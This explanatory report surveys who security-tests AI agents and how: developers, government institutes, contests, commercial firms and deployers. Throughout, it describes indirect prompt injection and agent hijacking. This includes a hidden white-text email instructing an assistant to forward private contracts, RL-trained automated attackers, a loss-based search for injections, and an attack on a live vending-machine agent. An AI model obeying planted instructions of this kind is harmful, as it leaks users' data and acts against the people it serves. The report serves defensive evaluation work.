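# Who should test the security of AI agents: developers, third parties or the platform the agent runs on

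## What is a security evaluation of an AI agent, and who can run one?

A security evaluation of an AI agent tests whether an attacker can make the agent act against the people it works for. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, that it uses to carry out a task in several steps. The software around the model, known as the agent runtime, runs the model, provides its tools and memory, enforces its permissions and keeps the logs. The developer, which makes the model or the agent product, can run the evaluation. So can the deployer, which configures the agent and uses it on its own data, or a third party, such as a security firm, a university or a government institute. Some platforms on which companies build their agents also have built-in testing.

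### Why agents need a security test of their own

When someone asks an agent to summarise a web page, the runtime joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one input, and the model predicts what text should follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the resulting weakness with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and have to limit the damage it can do.

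Staufer, Feng and colleagues observe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) that an agent can do harm directly. In a chatbot, the weakness produces bad text, and most of the harm comes only when a person acts on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds in its July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5 that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page, and the attacker need not pick a victim. The danger is greatest when the agent can both see private data and take actions.

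Testers therefore have to judge more than single replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the whole sequence of actions as the thing to test, since a sequence can do damage even when each step looks harmless. Some of the attacks it lists have no counterpart in a simple chatbot. For example, an attacker may write to the agent's long-term memory, so that the effect outlasts the session, or use one compromised agent to send malicious messages to another.

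### Attacks, and how testers count them

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model does what its developer has forbidden. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a prompt injection, in which a bad actor turns the system away from what its user intends. Security writers also divide prompt injections into direct and indirect. A direct injection is entered in the application's input box, for instance to make a chatbot reveal a secret in its setup text. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in an email, file or web page that the agent will later read, and needs no access to the application. Indirect injection is the main worry with agents, and in that context "prompt injection" usually means the indirect form. US government testers call it agent hijacking.

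Red teaming is attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5, with its extended reasoning on and its extra safeguards off. The attacks succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

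Experiments at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show the same sensitivity. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and exposes it to data that contains a malicious one. The hijack counts as a success if the agent completes the malicious task. The average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once and 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. The mildest task was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most severe was stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom, so the average is a poor measure of the likely damage. CAISI recommends looking at the results for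 each task separately.

The figure depends even more on how hard the attacker tries. A static test runs the same fixed list of known attacks on every system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular target, watches what fails and revises. The strongest ready-made attack in CAISI's tests succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to write new attacks for the same model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found a wider gap with Spotlighting, a defence that marks off parts of the input to help the model tell the user's request from outside material. Static attacks got through it as rarely as 1% of the time, while an automated adaptive search got through more than 95% of the time.

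Adaptive tests can overstate the risk from real attackers, so a high attack success rate in such a test is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Anthropic points out that its adaptive attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many tries, while a real attacker usually does not know the target set-up and risks detection with each attempt.

### An email assistant under test

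Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, looks like a question about an invoice. The stranger has added an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, to find the contracts among the employee's private files and forward them to an outside address. The runtime fetches the messages and passes their full text to the model. If the attack works, the model issues a call to the file-search tool and then one to the send tool. The runtime carries out both calls, and the employee sees an ordinary summary.

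Prompt injection is a practical danger. In 2025, Microsoft issued a public vulnerability notice for an email-based prompt injection in its Copilot assistant. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *LLMail-Inject* as a reason for their own experiment, in which they built a simulated email assistant, filled its mailbox with invented messages and invited the public to attack it. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get the assistant to send an email that its user had not asked for. At the hardest level, the email also had to leak a profit forecast from another message.

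A tester of the assistant in the example would keep the malicious email fixed and change the things around it, such as the model. The tester could also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or deployer writes for the agent, to see whether telling the model to ignore instructions inside emails makes a difference. The number of emails can matter too. In the LLMail-Inject contest, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted best when it had only two emails to summarise and did worse when the attack was among ten.

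The evaluation also covers tool permissions. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an assistant loses access to private files while it reads a stranger's email. The model may still try to follow a malicious instruction in the email, but it has no means of carrying it out. A tester who tries the attack with and without access to the files learns how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the limits on its permissions.

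A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions, and its effect can be large. On the hardest level of the email contest, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier trained to spot injections, 32% beat a second language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined. User approval is the last thing to vary. If the runtime asks the employee to confirm each outgoing message, the tester has to check what the request displays, because a box that reads "Send email?" without showing the recipient or the attachments gives no protection.

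A tester could instead paste the email into the model alone and check its response. That takes less work, but it can make the agent look either more or less secure than it is. In the main phase of the contest, about 24,400 attack emails led the model to make the forbidden call with exactly the right recipient and content. A test of the model alone would have counted all of them as successes, but detectors had flagged roughly seven in eight, which left about 3,000 complete successes in some 371,000 submissions.

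The opposite error, in which the model passes and the agent fails, is more serious. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, first alone and then inside a system of six cooperating agents that analysed shop sales. Alone, the model complied with 15 of 38 harmful requests. Inside the system, some requests that had failed against the model alone succeeded, and the model was more vulnerable when it was calling tools. Some other attacks worked only on the model alone. The study covers one model in one system, and the attackers had more chances inside the system (29 points in the agents' work, and five rounds of revision instead of four), which may explain part of the difference.

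Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding tests and 29.7% in the browser tests. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks, but nobody could have inferred the browser rate from the coding rate.

Some security flaws lie outside the model. An outside testing team, writing on Mondaq, describes a consumer assistant whose safety rules were stored in ordinary text files that the agent's own account could edit. The testers removed the rules, and the agent then helped them plan attacks. Questioning the model alone would not have exposed this flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends testing the whole system as well as its separate parts.

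### Who runs the test, whose tool it is, and when it runs

One party can supply the attacks for a security evaluation while another runs it, though the debate over who should test agents often treats the two roles as one. Anthropic's coding tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, but Anthropic's staff ran them on Anthropic's model, which makes this an in-house evaluation with an outsider's tool. The same system card reports another result under the heading "External Red Teaming", where "external" describes the source of the attacks. Gray Swan, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers built the benchmark, and contest participants wrote the attacks in it. Anthropic then ran the benchmark on its own models and reported the scores.

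The owner of a testing tool decides which attacks it includes and what counts as a success. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists tools from Microsoft, NVIDIA, ETH Zurich and the UK AI Security Institute, along with Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI. Many are open source, so testers can inspect and repair them. CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding attacks it lacked, such as running a malicious program on the user's computer. It then published the changes.

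A security test can run during development, before release, or on an agent already in production. Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary* (2026) argues for frequent testing because a company with 500 applications may test each once a year or less, while a model update can change an agent's behaviour without any change to its code. The argument accompanies the launch of a product that automates such tests, but it is plausible that agents change more often than they are tested.

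| Who runs the test | Whose tool | When | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A security company's | For a model's release | Anthropic uses Gray Swan's Shade on Claude Opus 5 |
| Government institute | A university's | Results published after release | CAISI uses AgentDojo on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Members of the public | The contest host's | For the length of a contest | Over 400 people attack 13 models through Gray Swan |
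| Maker of a customer-service agent | Promptfoo | Continuously | ASAPP tests its own agents |
| Deployer | The platform vendor's | Before launch and after each change | A company scans the email assistant it has configured (an illustration) |

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the contest in the third row, whose participants made more than 250,000 attack attempts and succeeded against every model at least once. Gray Swan has since relaunched its contests for agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The ASAPP case comes from Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026). In the last row, the deployer runs the test, but the vendor chose the attacks and may also have built the defences under attack.

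### Testing and runtime defence

Testing looks for security failures, while runtime defence blocks them as the agent works. Vendors often sell the two together. Help Net Security's *TrojAI unveils new capabilities to secure agentic AI beyond the prompt layer* (2026) describes a company that sells both Detect, which attacks a customer's agents, and Defend, which watches coding agents and stops injections as they occur. Defences can also simply limit what an agent may do. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions organisations that apply least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the access its task requires.

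At runtime, Anthropic's products use probes to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and some products also use a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 browser scenarios without these defences and in none with both switched on.

Only a test can establish whether a defence of this kind has any effect. In earlier trials of a browser agent, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards had contributed almost nothing, and Anthropic could not have learned this from a log of blocked attacks, because such a log holds only the attacks that the filter recognised.

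The best argument for in-house testing is that the developer's staff can attack a model before anyone else has it, switch each safeguard on and off, and retrain the model when an attack succeeds. An outside tester has no stake in the launch and may try attacks that the people who built the system did not think of. Tests built into the runtime can run on the agent that the deployer operates, with its real prompts, tools and permissions, and can run again whenever one of these changes.

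## Who tests AI agents today?

The developers of the leading models do most of the publicly documented testing, and a small group of outside organisations also tests some of those models. Far less information is available about the agents that other companies build on these models, or about tests by the businesses that use them. The table shows how the work is usually divided. An API, in the last column, is an interface that lets a program send inputs to a model and receive its outputs.

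| Tester | What it usually tests | At whose request | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own models and some of its own agents | Its own | Everything, including versions without safeguards |
| Agent platform | Its own software and default protections | Its own, or a large customer's | Its own code, but often another company's model |
| Deployer | The agent as configured for its business | Its own | Its own prompts, tools and data, but not the inside of the model |
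| Commercial testing firm | Safeguards, applications and agents | The paying developer's or deployer's | Whatever the contract allows |
| Non-profit evaluator | Dangerous capabilities, and tendencies such as deception | Usually agreed with the developer | Mostly an API, sometimes an early version |
| Government institute (CAISI, UK AI Security Institute) | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards, including resistance to agent hijacking | Its own, with the developer's consent before release | An API, and in some pilots the model's reasoning or internal documents |
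| Contest participant | The models or agents that the host puts up | The host's | Inputs and outputs |
| Bug hunter or independent researcher | Released products | A standing invitation, or nobody's | The same as any user |

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues compiled the AI Agent Index from public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five, such as Perplexity's Comet, operate a browser or a whole device. The other thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which businesses set up their own agents. The team filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and a second person reviewed every entry. The team did not attack any of the agents.

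The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results. The team found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30, and could document such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The remaining four agents fall into neither group. Eighteen agents have a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, or a vulnerability disclosure programme, which gives outsiders a way to report them, but having such a programme doesn't mean that anyone has tested the agent.

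Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across all 30 agents, the team found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. Enterprise platforms disclosed the least, with 66% of entries missing, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

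The team wrote "None found" where it found no public information, and "None" only where it could confirm that there was nothing. A company marked "None found" may still have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the report private, or published it in a language other than English or Mandarin. The team also recorded only information about the agent itself, so the entry would not include tests of the underlying model.

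Still, when a company publishes no safety tests, that is some evidence that it ran none. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries and could have pointed to tests that the team had overlooked. Only 23% responded at all, and four gave substantive comments. Nine agents have published scores on capability benchmarks, while only five have published internal safety results, so some companies publish measurements of what their agents can do but not of how safely they do it. Even if a company did run safety tests, unpublished results are of little use to a customer choosing between agents.

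HubSpot, which sells an agent platform called Breeze, had the firm PacketLabs carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack on its computer systems, but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of Perplexity's Comet, one of the most autonomous agents in the Index, though Perplexity has published research on defences against prompt injection. However, outside security researchers found in 2025 that Comet was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, and that an attacker could use a crafted web address to extract data from services connected to it.

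### Between the model and the finished agent

Almost all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tests a model, it tests a component of many agents. Outside evaluators can also focus on a few models. But testing a model cannot cover the tools, permissions and instructions that other companies add afterwards. Only four agents in the Index have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model.

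On an enterprise platform, responsibility for an agent is split. A HubSpot customer fills in a prompt template and decides which actions need approval and which events start the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agent, and customers cannot inspect the model, which comes from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls. Each party can therefore easily assume that another has tested it.

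Platform vendors mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. They hold certificates for their general security practices and offer guardrails as optional modules. Of the 13 enterprise platforms, seven explain in their documentation how customers can set up guardrails, but not how to isolate the agent from other systems. This leaves much of the work to the deployer. The deployer is the only party with the complete agent, but often has the least experience attacking agents.

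There is little evidence on how many deployers test their agents' security. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that 72% of enterprises have implemented or are scaling agents, while 29% have comprehensive security controls. It also reports that 65% monitor what their agents do, but few carry out red teaming. These numbers need some caution because NeuralTrust sells security for agents and gains customers if companies believe they are unprepared. Still, it is plausible that more companies monitor their agents than test them, since switching on logging is easier than hiring people to attack the agents.

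TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a larger survey, in which Cybersecurity Insiders questioned 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026 for a report by the security company Check Point. In that survey, 64% of organisations had agents in a pilot or in production, and only 26% considered their current architecture ready, or nearly ready, for AI workloads. Neither survey's headline figures separate companies that test their own agents from those that hire a firm or rely on the vendor.

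### Outside evaluators and what they can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys third-party assessment of the most capable models as of December 2025. Most of the specialised private evaluators are non-profits, and each tends to concentrate on one kind of risk. For example, Apollo Research tests models for deception, SecureBio tests whether they can help with biological weapons, and METR measures how long a task they can complete on their own. The work of Gray Swan, Haize Labs and FAR.AI is closer to agent security, because they test whether safeguards withstand attack.

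Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the leading models. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo has 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI has much less. With so few people, outside evaluators can examine the main models but not the thousands of agents that businesses build on them.

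Both institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the developers fixed some of the problems they found. Governments have also begun to test agents together. In July 2025, Singapore, Japan, the UK and six other members of an international network of government testing bodies announced a joint evaluation of agents.

Most evaluators have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they send inputs and read outputs as a customer does. A few have also seen some of the model's written reasoning or used a version without its safety training. Outsiders rarely if ever see the training data or the model's internal workings, and they seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch. Black-box access is less of a limitation for testing prompt injection than it sounds, because real attackers usually have no more access than that. But outsiders who cannot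 switch off the safeguards cannot tell whether the model resisted an attack or a filter caught it, so they do not know what would happen if the filter failed.

The rigour of the tests varies too. Evaluators have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing budget. They face tight limits on how many requests they may send, and the developer may update the model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Red teaming depends heavily on the testers' skill. Because there are few common standards, evaluators differ in the attackers they assume and in how they score results, so readers can seldom compare their evaluations.

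Public reports contain little information about who tests AI agents. Most published results appear in the developer's system card, which may mention outside testers without naming them or describing their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party assessment but does not identify the assessors. Outside evaluators negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, and these contracts often restrict what they may publish.

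The results also do not stay valid for long. An evaluation covers a system at one moment, and developers often change the model, or the software that coordinates several copies of it, without giving evaluators early access to the new version. Evaluators then cannot know whether their conclusions still hold.

For agent security, the most important limit on these tests is their scope. When evaluators get access to non-public information, they mostly use it to find out what a model could do if misused, or whether it deceives the people in charge of it. They much less often test the controls on a developer's platform, such as its ability to detect an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. A tester with a special account cannot properly examine such controls, because the developer may treat that account differently from an ordinary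 one. A third party may therefore have tested a model before release without anyone trying to hijack it through an email.

Some leading developers hire conventional security auditors, who follow well-established procedures for checking a company's networks and internal controls. Brundage and colleagues find that testing for weaknesses specific to AI is much less developed, so a company can have a strong conventional security record while its agents receive little outside testing.

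Third-party testing is voluntary for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model and sometimes for money, which gives them a reason to soften criticism.

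Several of the paper's authors work at evaluation organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and they relied on their own experience where they found no published source. They know the contracts and technical obstacles first-hand, but they also argue for more of the kind of work their organisations do. Their complaints about short deadlines and shallow access are specific enough for developers to contradict, and OpenAI's description of its practice, published two months earlier, matches their account on the main points of scope.

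Contests and bug bounties draw on a much larger pool of people. A contest like Gray Swan's tests many ideas quickly, but only against the set-up the host has built. A bug bounty applies to the released product, runs all year and pays more for more serious flaws. Brundage and colleagues recommend bounties as a complement to formal penetration tests, because bounty hunters look where they expect a reward and nobody checks that they have covered everything.

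### When developers invite outsiders in

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's third-party assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, these teams examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, help plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, and whether it tended to scheme. OpenAI gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming in a test.

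In a methodology review, outside assessors check OpenAI's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the models to become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to try this, so OpenAI did the retraining and, over several weeks, gave the assessors its results and details of its approach. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

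Expert probing relies on specialists' judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology experts to work through their own scenarios using a version of each model that refuses nothing. The experts then rated how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. It reviews and approves their publications before release. It treats red teaming, which it defines as stress-testing particular safeguards, and its work with CAISI and the UK institute as separate from the three kinds of assessment. Most of what this report calls security testing of agents would fall under red teaming. The examples OpenAI gives for its three kinds concern the harm a capable model might do, and none is a test of whether a stranger's web page can take over a user's agent.

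The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three possible functions for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the robustness of its conclusions with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI's methodology reviews are an example of confirmation, and its independent evaluations are an example of robustness testing. The Forum also counts adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards, as robustness testing.

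The Forum considers third-party assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous capabilities, when the developer is introducing a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far below the thresholds, some targeted confirmation may be enough. The Forum believes outside assessment complements internal testing but cannot replace it, because the developer's staff know the system best. The developer still decides whom to invite and when.

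There is a good case for this policy because qualified assessors are scarce, every additional person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk, and the few available experts are most useful where a mistake would do the most harm. But the policy fits agent security badly because its thresholds concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. A modest model with access to a company's mailbox may be far below every threshold and still be able to leak the company's contracts. Under the Forum's criteria, the developer of such a model would have little reason to call in outsiders, and the decision would fall to the platform or the deployer.

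### Large security companies buy the testing firms

A deployer that wants outside help usually turns to a commercial firm, and since 2024 larger security companies have bought several of these firms. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, was an early buyer. It announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 26 August 2024 (Lazar, 2024, *Cisco Acquires Robust Intelligence for AI Security*). Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) says the deal closed on 24 September 2024, although another Cisco page places the purchase in October. Robust Intelligence was known for automated red teaming and for a firewall that filters the inputs and outputs of AI applications. Cisco built a product called Cisco AI Defense on the firm's technology.

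Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 28 April 2025 that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. It reported on 22 July that the purchase was complete, in *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). Protect AI's red teaming is now part of Prisma AIRS, a platform that also scans models for flaws and protects agents while they run. On 16 September, Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera and said it expected to complete the deal by the end of the year. Lakera sells both red teaming and runtime protection. It also runs Gandalf, a public hacking game from which it has collected more than 80 million attack patterns.

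Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* reports other purchases of AI security firms: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. The $300 million price is an estimate because Check Point did not disclose the terms. These buyers sell security products, whereas OpenAI, which bought the testing tool Promptfoo, makes models and agents.

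Customers gain something from these mergers, because a supplier that both tests and defends agents can quickly build a filter against an attack that succeeds in testing, and a business has one contract to manage instead of several. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point are also still outsiders when they test an agent that runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. But each of them now has a defence to sell to a customer whose agent fails the test. In its announcement, Check Point says Lakera's platform detects over 98% of attacks with false alarms below 0.5%, but it does not describe the attacks behind those figures. If Check Point's red team tests an agent that Lakera's filter protects, it is an outside tester of the agent but is also testing its own company's filter.

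## How do developers test their own agents?

Developers employ people to attack their agents by hand, and some also train language models to do it automatically. In-house testers have early access to the model, control over its safeguards, and the source code. They see the full trace of each run (the agent's messages, tool calls and results) and often the model's private reasoning. They may also have a lot of computing power.

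### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, a model reads pages, clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a second language model that the company trained to hijack this agent. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

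The attacker has a harmful goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transaction. It drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across that text during an ordinary task. The simulator returns a trace of the agent's reasoning and everything it did. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection, then repeats the cycle several times before committing to a final attack. Training rewards the attacker if that attack works.

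The reasoning trace helps the attacker because most early attempts fail, and knowing only that an attempt failed gives little indication of how to improve it. The trace can show, for example, whether the agent noticed the planted instruction and why it ignored it. OpenAI does not show these traces to outside users, so a real attacker has less information.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its automated attacker because the harmful tasks take many steps and success appears only at the end. Most earlier automated attackers could make a model produce a particular phrase or one wrong tool call. OpenAI's attacker led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter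 of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently beat it, teaching the agent to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task. It can also use the attack traces to find weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany each request. If OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and repeat the process. By December 2025, OpenAI had retrained the agent in response to a new class of attacks and released the update to all Atlas users. However, it gave no success rates from before or after the update, so its account doesn't show how much the process helped.

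### Training attackers and defenders together

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, which the company trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned rewards when they both resisted the attack and completed the original task. Without the second condition, a defender could score well by refusing to do anything. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

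OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on its own copy of an earlier public contest. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

GPT-Red also attacked a working agent, an Andon Labs vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy and then used the resulting attack on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent whose internal design the attacker does not fully know.

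Training on GPT-Red's attacks has made OpenAI's models much more resistant to prompt injection, at least when the attacks are OpenAI's own. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had that training. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a higher success rate for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

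### How Google DeepMind and Microsoft do it

Google DeepMind also runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can plant text in the material Gemini retrieves but does not know what private data the user has. They are most concerned about injections that work on many users, because an attacker can write one and send it to everybody.

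To search for such an injection, the team tests each candidate on a number N of invented cases, each with its own private data and conversation. An automatic check counts a success only if Gemini calls a particular function with the private data in the right format. The search tries to minimise this quantity:

loss = (number of cases in which the injection fails) ÷ N

An injection that steals the data in 30 of 100 cases has a loss of 0.7. The team then measures the injection's success rate on cases left out of the search.

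This loss stays at 1 while every candidate fails, so it gives no guidance. An attacker who can see or estimate the model's output probabilities can use a finer measure, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model makes the harmful call in a given case. Raising p from 0.1% to 1% then counts as progress, although the attack still nearly always fails. A developer can read these probabilities directly. Shi and colleagues consider it realistic to give them to their attacker too, since outsiders can often approximate them.

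OpenAI deliberately gives the attacker in its tests more information than a real attacker would have, which should help it find more flaws. Google DeepMind assumes an attacker with information closer to what an outsider could obtain, so its tests should give a better idea of the danger from outsiders. However, those tests attack the model directly, without the guardrails that protect the Gemini products.

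Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to hijack. A model can also look secure only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instruction. Small changes to the attacks defeated many defences that had done well on a static test set, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Training on attacks made Gemini harder to hijack without noticeably harming its other work, and the team used what it learned from Gemini 2.0 to strengthen Gemini 2.5. But they say training is not enough, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend defences at every layer, from the model to the hardware it runs on.

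Developers cannot simply reuse their jailbreak tests to test agents. Those tests check for content that breaks the rules, such as racist language. An instruction to forward an email breaks no content rule, so a model that never produces forbidden content may still follow it.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's approach to red teaming, which imitates real attacks on complete products, not just on the models inside them. Microsoft's testers use a common scheme to describe the safety and security threats to each product. Microsoft acknowledges that many questions about how to conduct red teaming remain open, and that some people doubt how well it works. When Microsoft tested Phi-3, its family of small models, new kinds of attack still worked after several rounds of attack and repair.

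### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from tests that use Gray Swan's indirect injections against agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

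| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards with different results, and the two cards used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's set had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, while OpenAI's had 1,810. OpenAI's set was apparently harder, so the table exaggerates the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude is probably still ahead, because the difference between the sets looks too small to explain the whole gap. Anthropic ran the tests itself, whereas Gray Swan evaluated Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, with the model's safeguards on.

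Astra's card also lets readers compare an outside test with an in-house one. The share of GPT-Red's indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell to about one-eighteenth of their previous level. On Gray Swan's attacks, failures fell only to about a third. The two tests count failures differently, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against its own automated attacker, so the model had more practice with attacks of that kind.

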